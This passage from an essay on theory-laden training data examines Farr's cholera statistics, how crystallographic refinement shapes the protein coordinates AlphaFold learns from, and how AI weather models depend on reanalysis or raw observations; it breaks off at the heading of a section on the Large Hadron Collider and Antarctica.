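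Farr also published the death rates by water source. They were 15 per 10,000 in districts supplied from the Thames upstream at Kew and Hammersmith, 48 in those supplied from the New River, the Lea and the Ravensbourne, and 123 in those supplied from the Thames between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge. The three groups also differed in average elevation, at 105, 42 and 5 feet, so water source and elevation predicted much the same pattern of deaths. Farr tried to separate the two by dividing each group into higher and lower districts. We can compare his results with his own formula's predictions for each average elevation.

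| Water source | Mean height (feet) | Deaths per 10,000 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames at Kew and Hammersmith | 175 | 11 | 12 |
| Thames at Kew and Hammersmith | 35 | 19 | 47 |
| New River, Lea and Ravensbourne | about 60 | 37 | 31 |
| New River, Lea and Ravensbourne | 24 | 59 | 61 |
| Thames, Battersea to Waterloo Bridge | 10 | 77 | 99 |
| Thames, Battersea to Waterloo Bridge | about 0.5 | 168 | 168 |

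Within each group, the lower districts had higher death rates, and Farr took this as support for his law. But the formula fails badly for the lower districts with upstream water, which lost 19 people per 10,000 when it predicted 47 from their height. Their death rate was even lower than that of districts 25 feet higher that used other rivers. Upstream districts were also much richer on average, so this doesn't prove that water made the difference. Still, a decent learning system should pick up this kind of anomaly, and Farr had all the numbers he needed to see it.

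### The 2004 reanalysis

Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, tested the same data with a method that Farr did not have. They took the 1849 cholera death rates for his 38 districts and eight possible explanatory variables, and fitted a logistic regression. In general, this method models the probability p that a person dies as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

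where each x is a variable, such as elevation, and each b is a weight that the method estimates from the data. The weight on elevation then describes how the odds of dying change with height among districts that are alike in the other variables. This does for all the variables at once what Farr attempted by splitting his groups in two.

Water supply, elevation and the poor rate each had a significant independent effect. The regression did not support Farr's conclusion that elevation was the most important factor. Bingham and colleagues argue that, judging by the size of the effects, water supply most deserved further investigation.

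This is good evidence that the data in the table could already show that water was important, but weaker evidence about how much it mattered. Anyone comparing a change of water company with a change in height has to decide how many feet make a fair comparison. Thirty-eight districts is also a small sample for separating the effects of variables that rise and fall together, and the researchers knew from the start that water was the right answer.

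The remaining effect of elevation may partly reflect differences in water supply. Rotherhithe, which had the highest death rate in London at 205 per 10,000, got some of its water from ditches and wells into which drains and cesspools soaked. A variable that records only the main supplier would miss that, and elevation might partly serve as a proxy for it. John Snow, a London doctor, attributed the whole elevation pattern to differences in water supply in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855).

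Bingham and colleagues also think logistic regression would have changed Farr's mind. I doubt it would have changed his theory, since he already had an explanation for why dirty water should matter.

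## Protein structures as models fitted to X-ray measurements

Farr printed his death counts alongside his law, so Bingham and colleagues could fit a different model to them 150 years later. An entry in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of protein structures, lists a position for every atom that someone could place. Most entries made with X-rays also include the measurements behind those positions, so others can fit different models to them too. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, on the positions but not the measurements.

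A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The chain's backbone is much the same along its whole length, and each amino acid adds its own side chain. Entry 7AOJ describes thaumatin, a sweet-tasting protein of 207 amino acids from the West African plant *Thaumatococcus daniellii*. We use it here to show how researchers get a list of atoms from a crystal.

### From crystal to coordinates

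Thaumatin crystallises so easily that laboratories use it to test their equipment. Many other proteins crystallise badly or not at all, particularly flexible ones and those in cell membranes, so they are underrepresented in the archive. Crystallographers usually cool the crystal to about 100 kelvin to slow X-ray damage. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, point out that a protein's shape depends on temperature, the surrounding solution and contact with neighbouring molecules in the crystal. A cold crystal therefore shows the protein's shape in only one of the conditions that might interest a biologist.

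An X-ray beam scatters off the electrons in the crystal and makes a pattern of spots on a detector. Each spot, or reflection, comes from a wave with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (the position of its peaks). The brightness of the spot gives the amplitude, but the detector cannot record the phase. We need both to calculate the density of electrons, ρ, at a point x:

ρ(x) = (1/V) Σ |F(h)| cos(2πh·x − φ(h)).

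Here V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and |F(h)| and φ(h) are the amplitude and phase of reflection h. Wrong phases put the density in the wrong places even if every brightness is correct.

The depositors of 7AOJ found their phases by single-wavelength anomalous diffraction, which uses slight differences in brightness that certain atoms cause. In a more common method, molecular replacement, crystallographers take the known structure of a similar protein, place it in the new crystal by calculation, and use its phases. These can bias the new map towards the old structure. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* notes that the known structure traditionally came from an earlier PDB entry. AlphaFold's predictions are now often used instead, and *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where they worked after every search model from the PDB had failed. AlphaFold was trained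 on old entries and now helps to make new ones, on which later systems may be trained. This is the same kind of loop as the one between thermometers, and it is safe only if the measurements can still show that the starting structure is wrong.

A person or a program then fits the chain into the density map, and refinement software adjusts the atoms to reduce a total of the form

T = T_data + w·T_geom.

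T_data is the misfit between the measured amplitudes and those calculated from the model. T_geom is a penalty for unusual chemistry, typically Σ((b − b₀)/σ)², where b is a bond length or angle in the model, b₀ is its usual value and σ its usual spread. Suppose a bond between two carbon atoms is usually 1.53 Å long (1 ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), with a spread of 0.02 Å. A model that makes it 1.59 Å adds (0.06/0.02)² = 9 to the penalty. The weight w determines how much a departure from standard chemistry must improve the fit to be accepted.

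Crystallographers summarise the remaining misfit as the R factor:

R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|.

An R of 0.30 means that the differences between measured and calculated amplitudes add up to 30% of the measured total. A model with enough adjustable parameters can reach a low R by fitting noise. To guard against this, crystallographers keep a random 5 to 10% of the reflections out of refinement and calculate the same ratio on those alone. This second ratio, R-free, is like the error on a held-out test set in machine learning.

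Finally, the crystallographers deposit the coordinates and the amplitudes. In 7AOJ they gave two positions for one disulfide bond, a link between two sulphur atoms. Fadini, Li and colleagues (2026) report the refined shares in *AlphaFold as a prior* as 0.39 and 0.61, which are the depositors' estimates of the fraction of molecules with the bond in each position.

Anyone who doubts the result can go back to the amplitudes, and the PDB-REDO project systematically re-refines deposited structures. But the density map is an average over trillions of molecules, as Maddipatla, Sellam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inverse problems with experiment-guided AlphaFold*. Suppose two loops of a protein each point up in half of the molecules and down in the rest. The average density is the same whether the loops always move together or move independently, so no learner could tell which from the map alone.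 The faint scattering between the spots holds some information about joint movements, but standard processing subtracts it as background. To recover it, researchers would need the original detector images, which most entries do not include.

### How chemistry makes up for missing measurements

The resolution of a crystal structure is roughly the finest detail that the reflections can show, so a smaller number is better. If d is the resolution and V_m is the volume of crystal for each independent molecule, the number of distinct reflections is about

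N = (2π/3) × V_m / d³.

Thaumatin has about 1,550 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Each needs three coordinates and a B factor, which describes how smeared out the atom is, so there are about 6,200 numbers to fit. If V_m is 60,000 cubic ångströms, a typical value for a protein of this size, the measurements run out quickly as resolution gets worse:

| Resolution (Å) | Reflections | Reflections per fitted number |
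|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37,200 | 6.0 |
| 2.0 | 15,700 | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | 4,700 | 0.75 |
| 4.0 | 2,000 | 0.32 |

At resolutions worse than about 2.7 Å, there are more unknowns than measurements, and many sets of coordinates would fit equally well. Known chemistry provides the missing constraints. If we fixed every bond length and angle at its usual value, the shape would depend only on rotations about bonds, and a protein this size has roughly 800 of them. In principle, even 2,000 reflections could then be enough. Refinement software normally pulls lengths and angles towards their usual values instead of fixing them, but the effect is similar.

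Most of those usual values come from crystals of small molecules, which diffract much better than proteins. The values are therefore largely independent of any claim about how thaumatin folds, which is the kind of independence Kosso asked for. A crystallographer cannot work out from a table of bond lengths which way a loop should go. But the bond lengths in a 4 Å structure mostly repeat the values in the table. If a bond in the protein really had an unusual length, the data would not show it, and a system trained on the coordinates would learn the usual value as though someone had observed it.

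Crystallographers' habits also shaped the coordinates. Maddipatla and colleagues say that early crystallographers preferred to model a single shape, although researchers recognised decades ago that proteins in crystals take several shapes. Many entries list alternatives, but common software for viewing and simulating proteins often reads only the first.

### What AlphaFold inherited and what its designers added

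AlphaFold inherited all of this through its training coordinates. It learned mostly from structures of proteins that crystallise, measured in conditions that suit crystals and refined by people towards standard chemistry. Andrews (2025) argues in a philosophical paper, *The Immortal Science of ML*, that no scientific use of machine learning is free of theory, and lists what the designers of AlphaFold 2 added.

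AlphaFold 2 receives a protein's amino acid sequence and an alignment of that sequence with those of related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across many species, they may well touch in the folded protein, because a change in one can require a matching change in the other. The choice of related proteins and the interpretation of this pattern come from evolutionary biology, not from X-ray data. The system can also receive templates, which are known structures of similar proteins, so coordinates from the PDB can be inputs as well as the answers it is trained to predict.

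The designers then treated folding as a graph problem in three-dimensional space, with edges joining amino acids that lie close together. Their network keeps one representation of the alignment and another of the relationships between pairs of amino acids. Its 48 blocks refine the two together, and a further module converts the result into atomic positions. The whole process repeats three times.

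Andrews finds the role of theory most striking in the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. One term gives substantial weight to the orientation of each amino acid. Another, which the designers used during fine-tuning, penalises predictions that break the rules of geometry for the bonds linking the chain. Crystallographers had already used a similar penalty to make the coordinates, so the same chemistry enters AlphaFold through both the coordinates and the loss function. The assessment of AlphaFold's success also relied on existing knowledge, because the judges compared its predictions with structures that other people had determined.

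Some of these additions limit what AlphaFold can find more than others. A penalty for broken bonds excludes very little that occurs in nature, but the assumption of a single structure excludes more. Maddipatla and colleagues argue that training AlphaFold to predict one most probable structure biases it towards static snapshots, even where its training data include more than one shape. This is a concept limit, because the density often contains evidence of the other shapes.

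There is some evidence that AlphaFold exaggerates the regularity of its training data. For the 102 structures that Terwilliger and colleagues examined, 1.5% of side chains in the deposited models had unusual shapes, compared with 0.2% in the predictions. Some of the unusual shapes in the deposited models may be mistakes, but others are probably real, and AlphaFold would tend to replace them with more typical ones.

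### Comparing predictions with density maps

Researchers often test AlphaFold by comparing its predictions with deposited coordinates, but when the two disagree, the coordinates may be wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues wanted to compare both with something closer to the measurements. They took 215 crystal structures deposited over six months, all solved by the method used for 7AOJ, and made new density maps without any information from the deposited models. They then kept the 102 with an R-free of 0.30 or lower, including 7AOJ.

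The researchers still needed phases, which they got from AlphaFold. Following the procedure in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, they used a prediction as the search model, rebuilt it to fit the data, gave the result back to AlphaFold, and repeated the cycle. Any bias left in the maps should therefore favour AlphaFold.

Even so, the first predictions matched the maps much less well than the deposited models did, with a mean correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the mismatch came from gentle bending over long distances, or from parts of a protein sitting at the wrong angle to each other. When the researchers warped the predictions to remove such differences, the correlation rose to 0.67.

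The deposited models would be expected to score high because crystallographers had fitted them to these same measurements, whereas AlphaFold had predicted its structures from sequences. For a fairer comparison, Terwilliger and colleagues used 926 pairs of crystals in which molecules of the same protein were packed differently. Matching backbone atoms typically differed in position by 0.6 Å between the two crystals in a pair, but by 1.0 Å between a prediction and its deposited model.

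The side chains gave a similar result. Among those that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, 20% differed substantially from the deposited model and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. For the pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. On a scale where the map's average is zero, the average density at one side chain in entry 7VGM was 2.8 in the crystallographers' position and 0.1 in AlphaFold's. AlphaFold's prediction conflicted with the measurements even though AlphaFold had been used to make that map.

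AlphaFold's confidence scores help, but about 10% of the backbone positions it predicted with very high confidence were off by more than 2 Å. Some apparent errors may be real alternative structures. In entry 7T26, the density breaks up at the point of disagreement, which suggests that the chain takes more than one path there. AlphaFold may have predicted one of the less common paths.

### Bringing the measurements back in

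Several groups have recently tried to give structure models the evidence that the coordinates leave out. Maddipatla and colleagues work with AlphaFold 3, which starts from random atomic positions and removes the noise step by step. At each step their method also pushes a whole set of structures, called an ensemble, towards agreement with an experiment. In Bayesian terms,

p(X | a, y) ∝ p(y | X, a) × p(X | a),

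where X is the ensemble, a the amino acid sequence and y the measurement. AlphaFold supplies the last term, which is how plausible the structures are given the sequence. The other term is how well they account for the measurement, and for a density map the researchers use

log p(y | X, a) = −‖ρ_obs − (1/n) Σ ρ(X_k)‖₁,

the total absolute difference between the observed density and the average density of the n structures. This has the same two parts as ordinary refinement, but with AlphaFold's learned expectations doing much of the work of the chemistry penalty.

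The averaging lets the method find more than one shape. If a side chain points left in half the molecules and right in the other half, the map has two half-strength patches of density. Reproducing both patches requires two structures, one with the side chain in each position.

In entry 4OLE, from the human protein NBR1, crystallographers had modelled nine amino acids in two positions. AlphaFold 3 predicted only one of the positions, while the guided version recovered both. In entry 5TEU, the guided version corrected a turn that AlphaFold 3 got wrong and found an oxygen atom in two flipped positions that explained the density better. The later journal version, *Experiment-guided AlphaFold3 resolves measurement-consistent protein ensembles* (Maddipatla, Sellam and colleagues, 2026), also reports alternative shapes that nobody had modelled. Alex Bronstein, one of the researchers, told AIhub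 that the structural "blur" in a map "is precisely the signal we are looking for" (*Towards experiment guided AlphaFold*, 2026).

A better fit to the map that guided the model is weak evidence, since a large ensemble can fit noise. The first version of the method also produced some structures with broken bonds and colliding atoms, and the researchers had to discard these or repair them with a physical model of the forces between atoms. In a stronger test, on the protein ubiquitin, they guided the model with distances measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, then compared the predicted flexibility with magnetic resonance measurements that the model had not used. The correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.47 for unguided AlphaFold 3. An ensemble can still contain the right shapes in implausible proportions. In a follow-up, *Inference-time optimization for experiment-grounded protein ensemble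 generation*, some of the same researchers (Maddipatla, Rzayev and colleagues, 2026) write that guided methods often give thermodynamically implausible results.

These methods can therefore find shapes that crystallographers missed in a particular protein, but they haven't introduced a new concept, because crystallographers were already familiar with the idea of alternative shapes.

A density map also depends on the phases someone chooses. Fadini and colleagues avoid this choice for crystals by comparing the model directly with the measured intensities and their errors. Their method, ROCKET, keeps AlphaFold 2's trained weights fixed and adjusts the network's internal summary of the sequence alignment. After each prediction, it calculates how likely the measurements would be if the predicted structure were correct, then changes the summary to make them more likely. The researchers still need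 AlphaFold's first structure to position the model in the crystal.

To check that the measurements contributed, Fadini and colleagues also ran ROCKET without them, adjusting the alignment summary to raise AlphaFold's own confidence instead. This failed to bring the predictions closer to experiment in every case they studied. With the measurements, ROCKET improved 26 of 27 predictions for crystals with good resolution. It also appears to have corrected a mistake in a 3.82 Å structure of the protein HAI1, where the depositors had assigned amino acids to the wrong places along a stretch of chain.

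AlphaFold's assumptions were useful too. The researchers degraded a map of a vitamin transporter to 6 Å, and ROCKET used it to produce a model that agreed with an independent, sharper map down to details of about 3.6 Å. The degraded map did not contain those details, so they must have come from what AlphaFold had learned, which was correct in this case.

For the bacterial protein GroEL at 6.8 Å, ROCKET failed to find the correct shape, although the data favoured it. The correct shape would have scored 1,583 on the likelihood measure, but ROCKET's search got stuck at 1,448. No label caused this failure. For thaumatin, ROCKET moved the disulfide bond to the 61% position and left out the other position, because it builds one structure at a time.

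Other groups use cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), in which researchers freeze many copies of a molecule in thin ice, photograph them with electrons and combine the pictures into three-dimensional maps. This method needs no crystal, so the molecules can keep more of their natural range of shapes. In *Multiscale guidance of AlphaFold3 with heterogeneous cryo-EM data*, Raghu, Wetzstein and colleagues (2025) use such maps to steer an already trained model towards several shapes of the same molecule. Shenoy, Astore and colleagues (2026) train on the maps themselves in *Modeling Atomic Conformational Ensembles of Proteins via Test-Time Supervision of Boltz-2*.

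Their system, CryoSampler, starts with a structure from Boltz-2, a model similar to AlphaFold 3. A second network learns to move the atoms, calculates the map that the new positions would produce, and compares it with the real one. CryoSampler doesn't need maps labeled with atomic coordinates, although Boltz-2 was trained on coordinates from the PDB. After training on four maps of a channel protein called TRPV3, CryoSampler generated shapes for a related protein, TRPV5, without using any TRPV5 maps. The distance between the generated shapes and the real TRPV5 maps was 0.44, compared with 0.61 for Boltz-2 alone. The test covered one pair of related proteins, and Shenoy and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

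They also tried removing the penalties for unusual geometry. The structures then fit the maps significantly better but became chemically invalid. At this resolution, the maps alone were not enough to restrict the model to chemically possible structures.

People had done a lot of work on the maps that Shenoy and colleagues describe as raw. For TRPV3, the researchers began with particle images that others had picked out, sorted them to remove junk, and kept the 79,765 in the class with the best resolution. They assumed that the protein has fourfold symmetry and used software to describe its variation as five separate motions. Before CryoSampler learned the fourth motion, the researchers had chosen it because they recognised it as a "breathing" movement that TRPV5 shares.

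## Weather models trained on reanalysis and on direct observations

Most AI weather models learn from data in which accepted theory fills the gaps between measurements, as it does in the PDB's coordinates. Weather stations, balloons and satellites sample the atmosphere unevenly, and few instruments take direct readings over the open ocean. Meteorologists fill the gaps by combining the observations with a forecast from a physics-based computer model, a process called data assimilation. The result is called an analysis. A reanalysis repeats this process over decades of old observations with a single version of the model. ERA5, the reanalysis that AI developers use most, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives hourly values for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure on a quarter-degree global grid.

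### How a forecast and a reading become one number

ECMWF's assimilation method, 4D-Var, searches for the state of the atmosphere that best fits both a recent forecast and the observations from a 12-hour window. It does this by making the following total as small as possible:

J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x)))ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x))).

Here x is a list of all the grid values at the start of the window, and x_b, the background, is a short forecast of the same values. The first term penalizes departures from that forecast. The matrix B contains the usual size of the forecast's errors and how errors in one place or variable are correlated with errors in others. Because the formula uses the inverse of B, the penalty for a departure is small where the forecast is usually poor.

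The second term penalizes disagreement with yᵢ, the observations at time i. Mᵢ is the weather model, which carries x forward to that time, and Hᵢ converts the model's values into what the instrument should have recorded, such as the microwave radiation reaching a satellite. Rᵢ has the same role as B, but for errors in the observations and in that conversion. The crystallographers' total had much the same form, with a penalty for unusual chemistry in place of the background term.

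With one temperature and one reading, the matrices shrink to single numbers. Suppose the forecast is 280 K with a typical error of 1 K, and a thermometer reads 283 K with a typical error of 2 K. (A good thermometer is more accurate than that, but one spot may differ from the average over a whole grid square.) Then

J(x) = (x − 280)² / (2 × 1²) + (x − 283)² / (2 × 2²).

This is smallest where its slope, (x − 280) + (x − 283)/4, is zero, so

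x = (280 + 283/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 280.6 K.

The model's forecast gets 80% of the weight in the stored value, and the thermometer gets 20%. If the two error estimates are right, the blend has a typical error of about 0.9 K, which is smaller than that of either source alone. The forecast is itself partly based on observations, because it started from earlier ones. In the ECMWF slides *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) say that the information in ERA5 ultimately comes from observations and that the model fills the gaps.

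Anyone who kept the forecast and the weights could recover the observation from this blend, since (280.6 − 0.8 × 280) / 0.2 = 283. An AI model trained on ERA5 normally receives only the 280.6. Its training data also exclude most instrument readings, because ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, according to the same slides.

Some observations are missing because the theory can't handle them. Since the 1980s, forecasters have rejected most satellite readings affected by cloud because their models and conversions were unreliable in cloudy conditions. ECMWF has added cloudy readings from nine microwave instruments to its forecasts. But the conversion H is still so complex for cloudy infrared and visible images that global forecasting systems cannot use them, according to ECMWF's newsletter.

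Paul Edwards, who studies the history of information systems, treats this reliance on models as normal. In *A Vast Machine* (2010), he replies to people who distrust climate science because it relies on models that "without models, there are no data," as a book description on GlobalSpec puts it. Signals from scattered instruments become a global record only after passing through data models, and reanalysis uses a further kind of model to recreate past weather from those signals. The record is still not arbitrary. Danny Reviews' *A Vast Machine* describes how researchers go back to old ships' logs, work out which kind of temperature equipment each ship carried, and correct its readings individually. But weather services, which needed forecasts quickly, often threw away much of the original sensor data.

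### Training and scoring on the same product

Boucher and colleagues' slides list nine AI systems built on ERA5: GraphCast, Pangu, AIFS, FuXi, FengWu, Stormer, ArchesWeather, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM. They have different architectures but about the same skill. ECMWF developed AIFS and runs it operationally. Such systems depend on data assimilation for their training data and usually also for the analysis that starts each forecast. The slides cite the meteorologist George Craig's estimate that better models could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and better starting conditions by four or five. A system that learns only from analyses can improve on the physics model's forecasts, but it cannot correct the analysis it starts from.

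Developers often score these systems against reanalysis too. If the true temperature in the example above was 282 K, a system that predicts it correctly gets an error of 1.4 K, while one that predicts the reanalysis value of 280.6 K gets a perfect score. The score is still informative where the analysis is close to the truth. It's least trustworthy for variables on which analyses have known biases. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) lists precipitation and surface temperature among them.

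The same paper describes training one output of Google's current weather model on IMERG, a NASA rainfall product based on satellite data, and another on PARDIG, a different satellite-based estimate. The IMERG output had the lower error when IMERG was used as the truth, but the higher error against an American product based mainly on ground radar. The PARDIG output had up to 60% less error than earlier global models when judged against IMERG, 30% less against the radar product and 10% less against rain gauges. The gauge test used 24-hour totals rather than 6-hour ones, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the IMERG figure alone would give a very different idea of the progress.

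### Where reanalysis still enters the newer systems

Aardvark Weather was an early attempt to replace the whole forecasting chain with one learned system. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou et al., 2025) describes its three modules: an encoder turns raw observations into a gridded starting state, a processor moves that state forward a day at a time, and a decoder produces forecasts for individual stations. Once trained, Aardvark needs no separate weather model or analysis.

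Allen and colleagues' model relies heavily on ERA5 for training. Its encoder learned to estimate ERA5 states from observations. Its processor learned to predict the next ERA5 state from the current one, and was then fine-tuned on the encoder's output. Only the decoder had station readings as its targets. Allen and colleagues say they didn't correct for instrument biases because the encoder can learn to do so. But in pretraining, the encoder learned to bring instrument readings into line with ERA5, including any biases ERA5 has.

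WeatherNext 3 is a hybrid that starts from an ECMWF analysis and 12 recent satellite images and learns to predict analyses, satellite images, rainfall estimates, storm records and station readings. From 2016 onwards, it learns from ECMWF's operational analyses rather than from ERA5. For the hours between analyses, Rasp and colleagues used the physics model's own forecasts, up to five hours ahead, so for those hours the system learned from forecasts as though they were records of what happened. They also found strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. To correct these, they added 2,000 "pseudo-stations" an hour at random locations, with readings interpolated from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. This greatly reduced the biases and did not harm accuracy at real stations they had kept out of training.

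Weather-model data can be harder to notice when a system finishes its training on observations. *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (2026) presents a cloud-forecasting system that was first trained on CERRA, a European reanalysis, to learn how clouds evolve, and then adapted to satellite cloud measurements. The system also takes forecasts from MEPS, a physics-based model, as input.

Microsoft's ObsCast is trained and run without weather-model data. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to estimate conditions at weather stations from satellites, radar and nearby stations. They then applied it across a fine grid over the United States and trained a second network to forecast the resulting maps. The second network therefore also learns from an analysis, but one produced by a network trained only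 to match station readings. At stations whose readings the first network had never been given, its errors were 5.9% lower for temperature and 31.5% lower for humidity than those of an official American analysis.

On a global scale, ECMWF's GraphDOP goes furthest in replacing reanalysis with direct observations, using no ERA5 field as an input or a target. In *GraphDOP*, Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024) trained the model to predict 12 hours of observations from those of the preceding 12 hours. An encoder combines the observations into an internal state with 1,024 numbers at each of 40,320 grid points, a processor moves that state forward in time, and decoders use it to predict what each instrument would record.

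ERA5 still has a small role in preparing the data. For certain conventional observations, the team removed gross outliers by comparing each reading with ERA5, and they expect to drop this check later. They also built versions of the satellite data with and without bias corrections from data assimilation. In 2024 they left out atmospheric motion vectors, which are winds estimated by tracking clouds and water vapour between satellite images, because setting the height of such a wind usually requires a weather model. Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) added them in *Learning from nature*. The same paper describes GraphDOP as using "no prior knowledge", which is too strong for a system that learns from these winds.

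| System | Weather-model data in its inputs | In its training targets | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, AIFS and similar | Analysis | Reanalysis | Often the scoring |
| WeatherNext 3 | Analysis, with satellite images | Reanalysis, operational analyses and short forecasts, with observations | Pseudo-stations |
| Aardvark | None in use, ERA5 in the processor's pretraining | ERA5 for the encoder and processor | Scoring of global forecasts |
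| ObsCast | None | None | None |
| GraphDOP | None directly, but cloud-tracked winds since 2025 | The same | Outlier check against ERA5 |

### Skill by variable and lead time

The most recent detailed scores for GraphDOP come from *AI-DOP*, an ECMWF newsletter article by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026). It compares GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, for June 2022 in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, and scores both against instrument readings rather than an analysis. Forecasters identify heights in the atmosphere by air pressure; 850 hectopascals (hPa) is about 1.5 km up, 500 hPa about 5.5 km and 200 hPa about 12 km. The table lists these results alongside those of the other systems.

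| System and rival | Variable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GraphDOP and the IFS | Temperature at 2 m | Typical error of 1.8 K against 2.4 K at first, level by day 4 |
| | Wind at 10 m | GraphDOP ahead to day 10 |
| | Temperature at 850 hPa, wind at 200 hPa, height of the 500 hPa level | About level for 24–36 hours, then the IFS ahead |
| ObsCast and HRRR, a fine-scale American model | Temperature at 2 m | ObsCast ahead to 14 hours, slightly behind from there to 18 |
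| | Rain | ObsCast clearly ahead for 4–8 hours |
| Aardvark and GFS, an American global model | Most variables | Aardvark level or ahead at most lead times |
| | Height of the 500 hPa level | GFS ahead |
| WeatherNext 3 and ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | Temperature at 2 m | Error up to 40% lower at short lead times |

The Aardvark rows use 2018 ERA5 data as the ground truth. The other rows use readings from stations or other instruments, and WeatherNext 3 was tested on stations it had not trained on.

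GraphDOP's lead near the ground is large, but the comparison favours it in some ways. The IFS forecasts are used at GraphDOP's resolution, which is coarser than the operational version's 9 km or so. The comparison also covers only one summer month, and errors are higher in winter. Alexe and colleagues note that statistical correction can reduce the IFS's errors at stations by 10 to 15%. That would lower the IFS's error here from 2.4 K to between 2.0 and 2.2 K, still higher than GraphDOP's 1.8 K.

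In the upper air, the physics-based IFS keeps its advantage after the first day or so. Boucher and colleagues' slides from April 2026 show GraphDOP ahead at 12 hours, but its errors still grow faster. GraphDOP does especially well in the tropics over the first five days for temperature at 850 hPa and the height of the 500 hPa level. One weakness is that it uses only 12 hours of observations, whereas 4D-Var carries older information forward in its background forecast. ECMWF now runs a daily prototype and is experimenting with training a version of AIFS on observations.

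The pattern fits the theory-laden account of reanalysis fairly well. GraphDOP does best near the ground, where there are many thermometers and physics models have trouble. ECMWF began assimilating 2-metre temperature readings into its operational forecasts only in November 2024. In the tropics, the 2024 version of GraphDOP had an average temperature bias of −0.1 K at day five, compared with 0.9 K for the IFS. Theory still helps where instruments are sparse and the equations of motion are reliable.

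### What people still decide

Training a weather model directly on observations instead of reanalysis leaves most of the human decisions in place. The first version of GraphDOP learned from 17 of the thousands of channels measured by IASI, an infrared instrument. Engineers had already chosen what IASI could detect. Alexe and colleagues then favoured instruments that capture the large-scale temperature structure of the atmosphere, because meteorologists know that this structure governs the weather several days ahead.

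People chose the thermometer sites to meet other needs. WeatherNext 3's training data includes one network of roughly 5,000 airport stations and another, mostly in Europe and North America, that had about 15,000 stations in 2024. Measuring temperature at 2 metres and wind at 10 metres is also a convention. GraphDOP learns cloud cover partly from manual reports, in which a person estimates by eye how much of the sky is cloudy.

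Calibration introduces theory before any of these systems receives its data. The "raw" satellite records they use are mostly brightness temperatures, the temperatures at which an ideal emitter would give off the radiation the instrument received. Converting a detector's signal into this number requires calibration measurements and the physics of thermal radiation. Quality control then removes faulty readings, but a strict check can also remove accurate but unexpected ones, a risk illustrated by the flagged ozone readings over Antarctica.

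People also choose what counts as a good forecast. GraphDOP minimises the squared difference between prediction and observation, with weights its designers set for each satellite channel and each kind of conventional reading. Many of the channels respond mainly to the stratosphere, and Alexe and colleagues found that this left too little weight for the lower atmosphere, where the weather happens. Squared error also encourages blurry forecasts. A storm predicted in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where it was predicted and one where it occurred, so a smooth average scores better. These are concept limits rather than information limits, since different weights or a different score could extract more from the same observations.

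### A different route to the same quantities

GraphDOP's internal state could take any form that helped the model predict the next observations. Lean and colleagues looked for signs of what it had learned and found that its forecasts for an infrared sensor, a visible-light camera and human cloud reports all showed clouds in the same places, even over the South Pacific, where there are hardly any human reports. The model also learned to separate clouds from sunlight glinting off the sea, which can look equally bright.

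Another test used a version trained only on infrared readings from European weather satellites over the equator. These readings are not directly sensitive to surface air pressure, yet the system located a deep low south of Iceland and estimated its depth quite accurately. It also placed the jet stream correctly. The inputs lacked information about the side of the Earth outside the satellites' view, so the system's errors there rose to about those of a seasonal average, and it missed the deep lows in the North Pacific entirely.

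GraphDOP also learned how its instruments behave. A microwave sensor that scans from side to side measures through more air at the edges of its path, which can change the reading by about 10 K. GraphDOP reproduced this effect closely. When the researchers set the viewing angle to zero everywhere, the effect disappeared from its predictions and the air masses became visible. But they had supplied the viewing angle with each observation, and they don't yet know whether the network applies an average correction or something closer to the physics.

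Clouds, lows, jet streams and viewing angles were already in the textbooks. Boucher and colleagues also report in their slides that GraphDOP's winds reflect the standard balance between pressure differences and the Earth's rotation, and depart from it more near the ground. The network found these regularities without the equations, which is impressive, but nobody has yet reported a new meteorological concept from it. These tests were unlikely to reveal one because the researchers looked for structures they could recognise. The decoders are a further restriction because they can express the internal state only as quantities that some instrument or observer has recorded. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* that a user gets a forecast for a place with no instrument by supplying the details of an imaginary observation there, such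 as its time, position and viewing angle.

GraphDOP predicted the spread of sea ice without being given a label for it. In *Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2025) gave the model observations from 20 October 2022, just before a rapid freeze in the Arctic. Ice gives off more microwave radiation than open water at the frequency they examined, so its spread shows up in satellite readings. GraphDOP predicted most of that spread ten days ahead, though it predicted too little ice in the East Siberian Sea and too much in the Kara Sea. It couldn't report sea-ice concentration, the fraction of the surface that ice covers, which forecast users want. The researchers suggest calculating this afterwards from the predicted radiation, or adding satellite-derived products to the training data, which would reintroduce the human category.

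## Discarded and flagged data at the Large Hadron Collider and over Antarctica

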